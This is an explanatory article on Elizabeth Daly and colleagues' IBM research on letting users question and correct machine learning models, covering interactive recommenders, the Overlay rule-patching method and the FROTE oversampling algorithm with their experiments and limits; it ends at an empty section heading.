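# Elizabeth Daly's research on letting users correct machine learning models

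## From recommendations users can question to models users can correct

Elizabeth Daly, a computer scientist, leads the Interactive AI group at IBM Research in Dublin. She studies how people who did not build a machine learning model can find out why it gave an answer, and change its behaviour when the answer is wrong. She took up this subject fairly late. Her dblp bibliography, *Elizabeth Daly*, lists a 2007 doctorate from Trinity College Dublin on routing messages between mobile devices that are only sometimes in contact, using social network analysis to choose routes. She then worked with IBM colleagues, first on social software for companies and on recommending contacts and events, and later on traffic, housing and sales teams. Her publications on recommenders that users can talk to begin in 2019. She did nearly all of this research with others, most often Öznur Alkan, Massimiliano Mattetti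 and Rahul Nair of the same laboratory.

The work belongs to interactive machine learning, in which a person helps build a model by seeing its output, giving feedback, seeing the effect and adjusting the feedback. Models are usually built automatically, and experts in the subject have little control beyond preparing the data, according to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), an overview that Alkan and Daly co-wrote and a journal published in 2023. The best-known interactive method is active learning. The algorithm picks unlabelled cases, typically ones the model is uncertain about, a person supplies the right answer, or label, for each, and the model updates. This saves labelling effort, but the person finds out nothing about what the model has learned or what difference any one label made.

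### Recommenders that take an answer back

Recommenders were a natural place to try richer feedback, since the user of a film recommender knows best whether its suggestions are right. Most recommenders gave users hardly any way to object. Alkan, Mattetti and colleagues (2019) presented the Interactive Recommender Framework (*IRF*), a layer that adds conversation to an existing recommender that has none.

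IRF displays a list of items and, on request, an item's details, the reason for recommending it, and the system's profile of the user's tastes. To explain a recommendation, it lists the features that the item shares with the user's profile and stated preferences, giving more weight to features that are rare in the catalogue. The user can reply with a preference about an item or a feature, such as a genre or an actor. IRF can also prompt the user about the feature with the highest information gain, which is roughly the one where an answer would narrow the current list most.

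The reply then changes the ranking at once. The original recommender produces its list as before, and IRF measures how similar each item is to the preferences the user has stated (by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of feature weights). The new score is a weighted average:

new score = w × recommender's score + (1 − w) × similarity to stated preferences

With equal weights, a film that scores 0.8 from the recommender but only 0.1 on similarity gets 0.45, and ranks behind a film with scores of 0.6 and 0.7, which gets 0.65. On its own, this step can only reorder what the recommender has already returned. IRF also keeps a temporary profile of the user during each session, in which new preferences count heavily. When the session ends, it merges them into the permanent profile at a lower weight. The values there decay over time, so a passing mood does not permanently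 shape the profile. Alkan and colleagues built one prototype for films and one for jobs, on quite different recommendation algorithms, and had to change only the set-up files between them.

Testing with people whether the conversation leads to better recommendations is slow, and a clumsy interface can make a good algorithm perform badly. Alkan, Daly and Botea (2019), in *An Evaluation Framework for Interactive Recommender Systems*, therefore used simulated users, programs that each give feedback in place of a real person from a ratings dataset. The framework holds back the last fifth of that person's ratings and treats them as future choices. If a recommended film is among them with a good rating, the program accepts it. If the recommender explains a film by a liking for action and fantasy, and the held-back ratings suggest the person doesn't like fantasy, the program can object to fantasy.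 In one logged run, the first list, with *Trainspotting* and *Fargo* at the top, contained nothing from the held-back ratings. The program then gave positive feedback on Rob Reiner and negative feedback on Leonard Nimoy. The next list included *The Story of Us*, which Reiner directed, and one of the films on that list matched the held-back ratings. The metrics count successes per turn of dialogue, so a question that leads quickly to a good film scores better than a long run of ratings.

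This kind of simulated user never misses a mistaken assumption out of boredom, and it treats every feature with a below-average weight in the held-back ratings as a dislike. Real people critique their own profiles less reliably. The three researchers recommend using the simulation to tune a system before a user study, but say it cannot replace one.

Alkan, Daly and colleagues built a dialogue-based recommender of career goals in *Where Can My Career Take Me?* (2019). *Generating Dialogue Agents via Automated Planning* (2019), by an overlapping team including Botea and Muise, describes how a career-coaching conversation can run. A recommender proposes several long-term goals, and the user can choose one, ask why a goal is on the list, or reject them all. Once the user chooses a goal, another service computes a pathway towards it. The user can accept or reject the pathway, and the system recomputes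 it if rejected. Rejecting a list is weaker feedback than objecting to fantasy films, because it does not identify which assumption was wrong.

A third application let users choose which evidence the recommendations were based on. BP Connector, which an organisation with many business partners had already deployed, matches companies that need help with companies that offer it. At first it compared only the web forms that both sides had filled in, which were often incomplete or out of date. Alkan, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *Making Business Partner Recommendation More Effective*, added a recommender that searches past sales for relevant experience and another that predicts how likely a partner is to win the deal. Users can switch each of the three recommenders on or off in a chat window, and the system ranks companies by the sum of the scores from those left on. For example, a firm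 that only wants local presence can ignore sales performance.

### How people responded to the explanations

The largest experiment of this period with a known sample size was more about explanation than correction. In *Why or Why Not?*, Wilkinson, Alkan and colleagues (2021) built a film chatbot that justified its recommendations in different ways and tested it online with 310 people. "Why" justifications significantly affected how people perceived the chatbot, making it seem more transparent, while "why not" justifications had no significant effect. Perceived transparency affected people's sense of control and their trust in the system, which in turn affected their willingness to depend on its advice. Greater reliance is good only if the recommender is reliable, and these results are all about perceptions, but they support the view that giving reasons makes people more willing to rely on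 a recommender.

Alkan, Mattetti, Daly and colleagues followed the short 2019 demonstration of IRF with a fuller paper, *IRF: A Framework for Enabling Users to Interact with Recommenders through Dialogue* (2021). They connected the framework to two published recommender algorithms, ran offline simulations and online user studies, and reported that the results validated the approach.

The business-partner study was small but gives a closer look at how much explanation people want. Seven domain experts and five active users of BP Connector filled in surveys, and the experts then joined a focus group. Everyone saw three recommended companies, first with only a percentage match, then with a short explanation drawn from all three recommenders, then with a detailed one. With the percentage alone, five experts rated the recommendations good, one neutral and one bad. With the short explanation, two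 rated them very good and five good. With the detailed one, one rated them very good, four good and one bad; the seventh expert's rating is unaccounted for. The active users were neutral about the recommendations when they saw only the percentage and more confident with either explanation. Some participants found the detailed version too much to process, while others wanted as much information as possible.

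With numbers this small, the drop in ratings from the short explanation to the detailed one may be due to chance. Participants also saw the explanations in the same order every time, so a rating could reflect a second look at the same companies as much as the added text. Alkan and colleagues used this order because each explanation builds on the one before, and they call the study preliminary. Participants rated recommendations and explanations that the researchers had prepared, so the ratings did not test the on-off switches.

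### From understanding to control

These systems rest on the idea that an explanation gives a person something specific to disagree with. Teso and colleagues argue that users who understand what a model relies on can spot its mistakes and control it by giving feedback that addresses them. Their main early example is EluciDebug, an email sorter by Todd Kulesza and colleagues. It shows which words the model uses to tell work messages from personal ones and how much each word counts, and the user can raise or lower those weights. With ordinary labelling, the user could only mark a colleague's message about baseball as personal and hope the model learned the right distinction. With EluciDebug, people understood the system better and adapted it to their needs faster.

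Understanding a model doesn't automatically enable users to correct it, though, and correction is harder outside recommendation. Someone who tells a film recommender to drop fantasy is the authority on their own taste and changes their own list, but a bank employee who corrects a loan model has to represent the bank's policy, and the change affects every applicant it covers. Users like this employee need to see the consequences of their feedback before it takes effect.

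The model in such cases is usually a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as approve or reject. Each loan application can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for age, another for income and so on. The decision boundary is the line in that space where the classifier's answer changes. In many classifiers the boundary is too complicated for anyone to read directly, so Daly's group used Boolean rules to describe it.

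Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, build these rules from conditions. A condition consists of a variable, a comparison and a value, as in age > 30. Several conditions joined by AND make a clause, and a clause together with a class makes a Boolean rule, an if-then statement that assigns the class to every case satisfying the clause. One example would be:

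if age > 30 AND income > 50k AND education = Masters, then approve

The cases that satisfy the clause are the rule's coverage. Two rules conflict if some case satisfies both and they assign it different classes.

The group extracts rules from a model using BRCG (Boolean Rules via Column Generation), an algorithm that three other IBM researchers, Dash, Günlük and Wei, presented in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018). BRCG can produce a set of clauses joined by OR, so a case receives the class if it satisfies at least one clause. Thirty yes-or-no conditions already allow 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion possible clauses. Dash and colleagues formulate the choice among them as an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, which trades accuracy against simplicity. Column generation avoids listing every candidate. It starts with a small pool of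 clauses, searches for another that would improve the current solution, adds it to the pool and solves again. The procedure also bounds how far the chosen rule set can be from the best possible one on the training data. In a comparison with three recent alternatives, BRCG dominated the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on 7 of 15 datasets.

BRCG can learn rules from the true labels or from another model's predictions. Rules learned from predictions form a surrogate, a readable approximation of that model. To follow the model more closely, a rule set has to add rules for narrower and narrower slices of the cases, and it eventually becomes unreadable. A surrogate short enough to be useful will therefore probably misdescribe the model somewhere, and a user who edits it changes only the surrogate, not the model that makes the decisions.

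Teso and colleagues still see a clear advantage in feedback given as rules. Changing one clause affects many cases at once, and users can foresee the effect more easily than when they reweight a feature or relabel an example. They list two rule-based methods from Daly's group: Overlay, which applies a user's rule without retraining the model, and FROTE, which changes the training data to reflect the rule.

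### A lender changes its minimum age

Daly and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a lender whose policy is to approve any applicant who satisfies the rule above, which requires an age over 30, an income above 50k and a master's degree. A classifier trained on the lender's past decisions uses these three features and many others. The lender then lowers the age requirement to over 26. Applicants aged 27 to 30 can now qualify, but the classifier may keep rejecting them because it was trained on decisions made under the old rule.

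The lender can state the policy change in full by replacing one number in one condition, but teaching it to the model through labelled data requires retraining. Staff could relabel the old applications, which is laborious, or the lender could wait for enough decisions under the new policy to accumulate and turn away eligible people in the meantime. Active learning would reduce the number of labels, but the lender would still have to retrain, and a person may have to label a great many cases before the decision boundary moves at all.

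Daly and colleagues give two reasons for not replacing the model entirely with rules. Users can seldom write out every criterion, though they can easily correct one or two, and a rule set as accurate as the model might be too complex to read. A simpler fix would be a filter after the model that approves everyone aged 27 to 30 who meets the other two conditions. This is enough if the policy really covers *any* such applicant, but it fails when the three conditions sum up only part of what the model takes into account. The model may have rejected a 28-year-old with the right income and degree because of age, or because of something else in the application, such as existing debts. The lender wants to reverse the decision only in the first case, but the model outputs "reject" in both.

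## Overlay: applying a user's rule without retraining the model

To find out why the model rejected the 28-year-old's application, Overlay copies the application, raises the age to one that the old policy accepted, and runs the copy through the same model. If the model approves the copy, age was probably the obstacle. If the model still rejects it, something else in the application counts against the applicant. Daly and colleagues add this procedure to a trained classifier without changing the classifier, so a user's edit takes effect on the next application.

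### From an edit to a stored rule

Overlay requires a binary classifier and an explainer that produces Boolean rules. Daly and colleagues run BRCG on the classifier's predictions for each class, which gives one set of rules for approval and another for rejection. For each application, the user sees the model's decision and a rule that the application satisfies. The user can add or delete a condition, change a value or a comparison, or change the class. Suppose the model correctly approves a 40-year-old applicant, but the explanation is the lender's old rule (age > 30, income > 50k, master's degree). The loan officer updates the rule by changing "age > 30" to "age > 26".

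Overlay then stores a feedback rule with three parts: the original rule, the edited rule and a transformation function, *t*, which it infers from the difference between them. The function takes a case and returns an altered copy. Write e for the original clause and e′ for the edited one, where e(x) = 1 means that case x satisfies the clause and e(x) = 0 means that it doesn't. If the user has kept the class, *t* has to meet this condition:

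e′(x) = 1 if and only if e(t(x)) = 1

An applicant satisfies the new clause exactly when the altered copy satisfies the old one. The old clause approximates what the model has learned, so the alteration translates the new policy into terms the model already handles. For the officer's edit, *t* changes any age from 27 to 30 into 31 and leaves every other age unchanged. The new value is the old threshold plus a margin, which defaults to 1 and can be adjusted for each feature.

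If the policy had instead tightened from age > 26 to age > 30, *t* would turn ages 27 to 30 into 25, one year below the old threshold. For a categorical feature, *t* substitutes another value from the list. If the user replaces "Masters" with "Doctorate", *t* has to change a doctorate to a master's degree and a master's degree to something else.

When the user changes the class as well, the condition flips:

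e′(x) = 1 if and only if e(t(x)) = 0

Suppose the old rule approves people over 26 who meet the other two conditions. The lender decides to reserve the loan for younger borrowers, so the user edits the age to > 30 and changes "approve" to "reject". A 40-year-old with the right income and degree satisfies the edited clause, so *t* sets the age to 25, and the old approval rule no longer applies. Taken literally, the condition on *t* can't hold for everyone. A 40-year-old on a low income fails the edited clause, and no change of age would make that person satisfy the old one. This does little harm in practice, because Overlay only alters cases that satisfy at least one of the two clauses.

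### What happens to the 28-year-old

The 28-year-old has an income of 60k and a master's degree, and the model has rejected the application. Overlay proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the model's answer, "reject", and finds the rejection rules that the applicant satisfies.
2. It looks up any feedback rules filed under those explanations and that answer. The officer's edit is under an approval rule, so this search misses it.
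3. It goes through the remaining feedback rules and checks whether the applicant satisfies either the original or the edited clause. At 28 the applicant satisfies only the edited one, which calls for approval.
4. Because the model's answer differs from the class in the edited rule, Overlay changes the age to 31 and queries the model again.
5. If the model now approves, Overlay returns the approval with the edited rule and a description of the change to the age.

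If the model's first answer had matched the edited rule, there would have been no second query. After retraining, the explainer may stop producing the rule that the officer edited, even though the lender's policy still applies. The pass through the remaining rules also finds the edit in that case.

### Soft and hard constraints

Suppose two applicants, both 28, have the same income and degree, but one has no debt and the other is heavily in debt. The model rejects both. With their age set to 31, it approves only the debt-free applicant, whom Overlay then approves in either of its two modes. With a soft constraint, Overlay uses the model's prediction for the altered application, so the indebted applicant stays rejected. With a hard constraint, Overlay uses the class in the user's rule and approves the indebted applicant regardless of that prediction. Daly and colleagues included the hard mode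 for uses such as regulatory compliance, where the rule has to hold.

The soft mode avoids the drawbacks of both an output filter and a pure rule system, because the second query tests whether age caused the rejection and the model still uses all the information that the rule leaves out. The hard mode loses much of this advantage because it behaves much like the filter in the cases it covers.

The hard mode can also overcorrect when a user tightens a rule. If a case satisfies the old clause but not the new one, Overlay assigns it the opposite class, even though an applicant who fails one rule for approval may still deserve approval on other grounds. In the soft mode, the model can still approve that applicant at the altered age of 25.

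The soft mode's test of the cause also has a weakness, because the altered value comes from a BRCG clause that only approximates the model's decision boundary. Logistic regression, the classifier in all of Daly and colleagues' experiments, has no sudden step at age 30. It adds up a weighted contribution from each feature, so each extra year changes the score by the same amount. Suppose a year adds 0.1 to the score, which is the logarithm of the odds of approval. Changing an applicant's age from 28 to 31 then raises a 45% probability of approval to about 52%, which is enough for approval, but raises 35% only to about 42%. The second applicant stays rejected, although the model would approve an otherwise identical application at age 35. The test misses that age was part of the reason because a three-year change was too small. Daly and colleagues mention a possible alternative, which is to search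 for a "flip point", the smallest change to one numeric feature that reverses the model's answer.

### Correcting explanations by retraining

The closest earlier method is explanatory interactive learning. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) implements it with an algorithm named CAIPI. Like active learning, CAIPI picks cases for a person to label, but it also shows the model's prediction and the features that contributed most to it. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects the label. If the prediction is right for the wrong reasons, the user marks the features that should not have counted. CAIPI then makes copies of the case with the same label but with, for instance, random values in the marked features, adds them to the training data and refits the model.

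Teso and Kersting tested the correction step on pictures of clothing in which small patches of pixels indicated the correct label during training but were random in the test. A neural network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly without corrections, 82% with one corrective copy for each training picture, and 85% with three.

Marking a feature as irrelevant would not help the lender, though, because age still matters under the new policy. Only the threshold has changed, and an edited rule can express that. CAIPI's corrections also take effect only after the model is refitted, which may be too slow for something like a spam filter. But refitting makes those corrections part of what the model has learned, whereas Overlay leaves the model unchanged and has to reapply its corrections to every relevant case.

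### Experiments with a simulated user

Daly and colleagues tested Overlay on four public datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection for comparing machine learning methods.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Accuracy of BRCG's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 958 | 9 | 99.2% |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 17 | 90.3% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 32 | 97.6% |
| Banknote | 1,372 | 5 | 97.6% |

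A simulated user supplied the corrections, drawing them from rules that BRCG had learned from the whole dataset. In the bank data, where the task is to predict whether a client will open a term deposit, one rule predicted "yes" if the last call lasted more than 280 seconds and a measure of change in employment was −3 or lower. Daly and colleagues ran every experiment 50 times, shuffling the data each time.

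They first studied the period between retrainings. They held back 20% of the data for testing and divided the rest into four equal slices. They trained the model on one slice, then passed the next slice through Overlay case by case. If no feedback rule applied to a case, the program compared the model's label and explanation with the simulated user's, and stored the user's version as a feedback rule if the two differed. After each slice, they retrained the model on all the data so far.

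Overlay's soft mode improved on the model's accuracy between retrainings. In most cases it also beat the hard mode, which suggests that the model still contributed something the rules lacked. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where the hard mode beat both the soft mode and the model alone. Daly and colleagues attribute this to the game being rule-based by definition.

They then froze the model inside Overlay after training it on the first 20% of the data, while an ordinary model kept retraining with each new slice. On tic-tac-toe, the ordinary model overtook Overlay's soft mode after one retraining. On the banknote data, freezing the model made relatively little difference, so a fifth of the data plus the rules was nearly enough.

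The last experiment compared Overlay with active learning. Both began with a very poor model trained on 2% of the data, about 11 cases for breast cancer and about 900 for bank marketing. The active learner selected the ten cases with the least certain predictions, received their true labels and retrained, then repeated this 20 times. Overlay received the same cases with labels and rules, but did not retrain the model. Active learning soon overtook Overlay's soft mode, but the hard mode rapidly overtook active learning.

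The soft mode fails because changing an input only helps if the model responds sensibly to the changed version, and a model trained on 11 patients has little basis for doing so. Daly and colleagues propose watching for the point when the two modes start to disagree often, because the model may then be too out of date and need retraining.

### How much the results show

Daly and colleagues take the hard mode's win over active learning as evidence that feedback rules can have more impact than labels. But the comparison favoured the rules, which the simulated user drew from all the data, including the test cases. Including the test cases may not have mattered much in itself, because a handful of short rules can't encode many individual cases. A bigger advantage was that each rule summarised a pattern from the entire dataset, while the active learner had only its initial 2% and at most 200 more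 labels. The hard mode then applied those rules directly. The result shows that a few good rules from a well-informed source are more useful than a couple of hundred labels, but not that a person could supply rules that good.

None of the three experiments included a change of policy, either. The correct answers stayed the same, and the simulated user filled in what a model with too little data had missed. The lender's model has plenty of data, but some of the old answers are now wrong. Overlay may well handle that, since moving one threshold is a small edit, but the experiments didn't test it. The simulated corrections were also unlike anything a policy expert would write, since few people could say whether a rule about bank deposits should set the employment measure at −3.

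*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how well real people correct explanations, with 713 participants in total. Each participant looked at blurred photographs with a box marking where a fictitious classifier had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The feedback was generally good, and the order in which people saw right and wrong boxes had only a small and inconsistent effect on its quality. This is encouraging for correction in general, but finding a face takes little expertise, while editing a loan rule requires knowing the policy and foreseeing whom the new clause will cover.

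Daly and colleagues also assumed that no two feedback rules conflict, though rules from different users easily could. If one officer lowers the age limit to 26 and another adds a rule rejecting everyone under 30 who works in sales, a 28-year-old salesperson with the right income and degree falls under both. Overlay has no procedure for deciding which rule applies. Daly and colleagues say that a deployed version would need to analyse conflicts and show users which other rules an edit affects.

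Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, argue that the right way to resolve a conflict between new and existing rules depends on the setting. A developer's correction to an unfinished model should override the existing rules. When a group of experts is evaluating a model, new and existing rules should carry similar weight, and once a model is in wide commercial use, existing knowledge should normally take priority. They also warn against accepting only part of a user's rule, because this could introduce bias, for example if the accepted part covers only an ethnic minority.

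Overlay doesn't preview an edit's consequences either. Lee and Teo's later decision-support system, RuleEdit, lets users change a threshold in a rule and see the projected effect on the model's performance before they commit to the update. They developed it with data from 15 stroke survivors and 10 healthy people.

### A patch

Daly and colleagues describe Overlay as a "patch" or "bandaid" and don't expect it to beat a model trained on enough correctly labelled data. They consider it most useful for small corrections to features that people understand, such as a new age threshold or an extra category. If the user's rule is too far from what the model has learned, the soft mode stops working, leaving only the hard mode. Teso and colleagues likewise report that results get worse when the intended behaviour is too far from the model's.

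Patches also accumulate. *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which all four of Overlay's authors co-wrote, points out that even one expert could write many feedback rules, and that a model surrounded by patches may become too complicated to maintain. The extra step at prediction time can also cause delays in finance or spam detection. In the FROTE paper's own tests, its method outperformed both of Overlay's modes. The 2021 Overlay paper had already treated a rule as temporary. Once training had caught up with the policy, the lender could turn the rule into a constraint on the training process.

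## FROTE: writing a user's rule into the training data

Overlay's patches accumulate, add delays and suit only small edits, so Alkan and colleagues looked for a permanent alternative. Their algorithm, FROTE (Feedback Rule-Based Oversampling Technique), alters the training data so that a model retrained on it follows the user's rule. Diptikalyan Saha and Dennis Wei joined the four Overlay researchers on the project, and the team presented FROTE at MLSys, a machine learning systems conference, in August 2022.

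FROTE works with any algorithm that takes training data and returns a classifier, including proprietary software that the user can't inspect. The result is an ordinary model that needs no table of rules or second query and can have more than two classes.

### What the edit has to achieve

A retrained model can go wrong by ignoring the rule, or by following it and getting worse at everything else. FROTE combines both kinds of error in one quantity, J, and tries to make it as small as possible:

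J = Σ P(rule r covers the case) × E[L₁(model's answer, rule's answer)] + P(no rule covers the case) × E[L₂(model's answer, true label)]

The sum runs over the feedback rules. E is an average over the cases that the rule covers or, in the last term, over the cases that no rule covers. L₁ and L₂ are losses, which in the simplest version are 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. The first part of J then shrinks as the model agrees with the rules more often, and the second part measures ordinary error on the cases that no rule covers.

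Suppose the lender's new rule covers 10% of applications. The model disagrees with the rule on 40% of those and is wrong on 10% of the rest, so J is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13. An edit that removed every disagreement and changed nothing else would reduce J only to 0.09. The paper reports 1 − J, which would rise from 0.87 to 0.91. A small change in this score can therefore reflect a large change in agreement with the rule.

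J does not depend on the true label for cases covered by a rule. The ideal model would approve both the heavily indebted 28-year-old and the debt-free one, because both satisfy the lender's clause. In this respect FROTE is closer to Overlay's hard mode than to its soft mode. A lender who still wants to reject indebted applicants must add a debt condition to the rule.

### Making new cases from old ones

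The lender's records include applicants aged 27 to 30 whom staff rejected under the old policy despite the right income and degree. If the lender permits it, FROTE starts by relabelling these cases "approve" or dropping them. Some organisations may not want their records altered, in which case FROTE keeps the contradictory cases and only adds new data. Relabelling has no effect if the records contain no such applicants, for example because people under 31 knew not to apply.

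To create the missing cases, FROTE adapts a method for a different problem. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, dealt with datasets where one class is rare. In their mammography data, a classifier that always gave the commoner answer would be right 97.68% of the time, as Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) recall in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review of the method's history. SMOTE takes a case x from the rare class, picks one of its five nearest neighbours x′ in that class, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

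new case = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

The alternative is to duplicate the rare cases. On the mammography data, heavy duplication led to much larger decision trees than SMOTE did, and these larger trees were worse at recognising the rare class.

FROTE looks for neighbours that satisfy the same feedback rule, whatever their class, and takes the new case's label from the rule. Suppose one past applicant was 27 and earned 60k, another was 29 and earned 80k, and both had a master's degree. At the midpoint (λ = 0.5), FROTE creates a 28-year-old with a master's degree who earns 70k, and labels this applicant "approve" even if the bank rejected both real applicants. It interpolates other numbers, such as existing debt, in the same way. For a categorical feature such as occupation, it uses the most common value among the neighbours. The invented applicants therefore resemble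 real ones in the features that the rule doesn't mention.

This requires at least six covered cases, one to start from and five neighbours. If a rule covers fewer, FROTE temporarily drops the condition whose removal adds the most cases, and repeats this until there are enough. Suppose only three past applicants meet all the lender's conditions, but 15 would without the age condition, 10 without the income condition and 40 without the degree condition. FROTE then ignores the degree when choosing cases to interpolate between. The cases it generates must still satisfy the full rule, so it gives each of them a master's degree.

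### The loop

The user sets the maximum number of rounds and the oversampling fraction q, which is the most data FROTE can add as a fraction of the original data. With 1,000 original cases, q = 0.5 and 50 rounds, FROTE can add up to 500 cases and proposes 500 / 50 = 10 in each round.

In each round, FROTE generates a batch, retrains the model with the batch included, and keeps the batch only if the loss falls. The loss gives equal weight to model-rule agreement and to performance outside the rules' coverage, because the share of future cases the rules will cover is unknown. Outside performance is measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. If agreement is 60% and the F1 score is 0.90, the combined score is 0.75. A batch that takes them to 70% and 0.89 raises the combined score to 0.795,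 which lowers the loss, so FROTE keeps it. If the next batch takes them to 71% and 0.87, the combined score drops to 0.79 and FROTE discards it. The loop ends when it reaches either limit.

Ideally, FROTE would start each batch from the covered cases that reduce the loss most. Finding them would mean retraining the model for an enormous number of possible selections, and even estimating each case's effect with a faster stand-in model was too slow. Alkan and colleagues therefore tried two shortcuts. The simpler one picks covered cases at random. The other solves an integer program that gives borderline cases a weight of 3 and all others a weight of 1. A case is borderline if its ten nearest neighbours are split fairly evenly between the model's answer for that case and other answers. The program maximises the total weight while keeping the number of cases chosen for each rule within set bounds.

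Neither shortcut was clearly better. Over 24 combinations of dataset and classifier, random selection gave the larger improvement in 11 and integer programming in 8, with 5 ties to three decimal places. Integer programming generally added fewer cases. With logistic regression on nursery school application data, it enlarged the dataset by 3% on average, compared with 14% for random selection. Alkan and colleagues suggest that random selection may do well because it is less prone to overfitting, which is a risk because FROTE checks each batch on the training data and not on new cases.

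### Doubtful and conflicting rules

A feedback rule in FROTE can specify a probability for each class instead of a single class. A lender who is 80% sure of an approval rule can have FROTE label four in five of the generated cases "approve" and the rest "reject".

Alkan and colleagues tried this with a deliberately mistaken expert, whose rule had no effect on the test data. With logistic regression on the wine data, the model's match with the real labels in the covered region improved by 0.338 when the rule's probability was set to 100%, and by 0.448 when it was set to 60%. The original training data had no cases in that region, which may be why even a mistaken rule helped. On the mushroom data the best setting was 80%, and on the breast cancer data the probability hardly mattered. The overall score showed no clear pattern. The right probability depends on how wrong the expert is, which nobody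 knows in advance. Teso and colleagues also point out that experts find it difficult to supply probabilities.

Probabilities can also help settle conflicts between rules. In the earlier example of two loan officers, one rule approved a 28-year-old salesperson and the other rejected the same applicant. The lender could exclude such applicants from both rules, so that the model learns how to treat them from the rest of the data. It could write a separate rule for the overlap that mixes the two, for instance with a 50% probability of approval, although this wouldn't steer the model toward either answer. Or it could ask the officers to agree. Like Overlay, FROTE requires rules that don't conflict, but it comes with these options for resolving conflicts. Somebody has to apply them before the algorithm starts.

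### Experiments

Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE on eight UCI datasets, from 569 breast cancer cases to 45,222 records in Adult, a census dataset about income. The classifiers were logistic regression, random forests (many decision trees that vote) and LightGBM (trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it).

The rules came from a simulated user. A program extracted rules from an initial model with BRCG, then distorted each one by reversing a comparison, changing its value and adding a condition from another rule. For example, "age ≥ 30 AND income > 50k" might become "age ≤ 45 AND income > 50k AND married". Each distorted rule covered between 5% and 25% of the data. The researchers varied the share of covered cases the model could train on, from none to 40%, and kept the rest for testing.

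Adding synthetic cases improved the score more than relabelling did, on all eight datasets and with all three classifiers. The gains were largest when the training data held no cases covered by the rule, as would happen for a lender with an entirely new policy. They were also larger for logistic regression, which gives each feature the same weight everywhere and so needs many added cases to change its answers in one region. The gains persisted with up to 20 rules at once, but on some datasets the team couldn't find 15 or 20 conflict-free rules among 500 candidates. An organisation with many rule writers would probably have to resolve conflicts often.

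The size of the gain varied widely. In the comparison of selection methods, logistic regression with random selection gained 0.354 in agreement and lost 0.023 in F1 on the wine data, for an overall improvement of 0.056. For a random forest on the breast cancer data, the average overall improvement was 0.000 when rounded to three decimal places.

To compare FROTE with Overlay, the team used the three datasets that have only two classes. In each of the 50 runs, they drew three rules and left half of the covered cases in the training data. The table gives the average change in 1 − J.

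| Dataset | Classifier | Soft Overlay | Hard Overlay | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Logistic regression | −0.008 | −0.237 | +0.030 |
| Breast cancer | Random forest | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| Breast cancer | LightGBM | +0.006 | −0.207 | +0.033 |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | +0.001 | −0.158 | +0.014 |
| Mushroom | Random forest | +0.001 | −0.153 | +0.009 |
| Mushroom | LightGBM | −0.017 | −0.150 | +0.009 |
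| Adult | Logistic regression | −0.015 | −0.107 | +0.025 |
| Adult | Random forest | +0.114 | −0.121 | +0.036 |
| Adult | LightGBM | +0.102 | −0.018 | +0.240 |

FROTE did best in eight of the nine rows. The exception was the random forest on Adult, where soft Overlay was well ahead, although Alkan and colleagues describe FROTE as better on all the datasets.

Hard Overlay scores poorly because of cases outside the rules' coverage. On the mushroom data, it raised model-rule agreement by about 0.2, several times as much as FROTE did, but its F1 score on cases outside that coverage fell by about 0.17. This is probably because the hard mode assigns the opposite class to cases that satisfy only the original clause, and there must have been many such cases after such drastic edits.

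### How far the evidence goes

Overlay was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the distorted rules were nothing like the small corrections that Daly and colleagues recommend it for. Moving an age limit from 30 to 26 is a much milder edit. The results show that FROTE can handle drastic changes, but they are little help in deciding which method the lender should choose.

It is also unclear how much of FROTE's lead came from the synthetic cases. The team used relabelling in all but one of its experiments, and here half of the covered cases were available to relabel, while Overlay did not benefit from relabelling. A fourth column with results for a model retrained on the relabelled data alone would have been useful.

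On cases the rules cover, the score measures how often the model follows the rules, since the rules themselves supply the right answers. That makes sense for a lender's policy, which is correct because the lender has adopted it, but less sense for a doctor's belief about tumours, which may be false. Only the experiment with the mistaken expert examined that possibility.

Alkan and colleagues report that adding cases beyond some point, which depends on the model and the data, hurts overall performance more than it improves agreement. The check after each batch should limit this, but it weights agreement and F1 equally, which can let harmful batches through. For example, a batch that raised agreement by four points and lowered F1 by two would pass, even though it would make the overall score worse if the rule covered a tenth of all cases.

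Each edit could take up to 200 rounds of retraining, within a limit of 24 hours. That is practical for logistic regression on a few thousand rows, but not for a model that takes hours to train. All the data were tabular, although the team thinks rules about parts of an image might work similarly.

Intharah and colleagues later tested SMOTE itself with random forests and gradient boosting, the family that LightGBM belongs to. Models trained with SMOTE were no better at ranking cases by how likely they were to belong to the rare class than models trained on the unaltered data. Adjusting the threshold at which a model predicts "yes" gave a better balance between the classes than SMOTE did. SMOTE also made predicted probabilities less accurate in 470 of 636 pairings of dataset and classifier.

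Much of this criticism doesn't apply to FROTE. SMOTE's new cases only rearrange information already in the data, while FROTE's labels add a policy that the data lack. And no single threshold can express a change that affects only applicants aged 27 to 30. But the problem with probabilities may well apply to FROTE too. It can enlarge the dataset by half with cases labelled by the rules, so the model may train on a far higher share of approvals than the lender will grant. Alkan and colleagues measured agreement and F1, neither of which would show whether the model had begun to overstate the chance of approval. A lender that uses these probabilities to set interest rates would need to check them after an edit.

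### Advice without a rule

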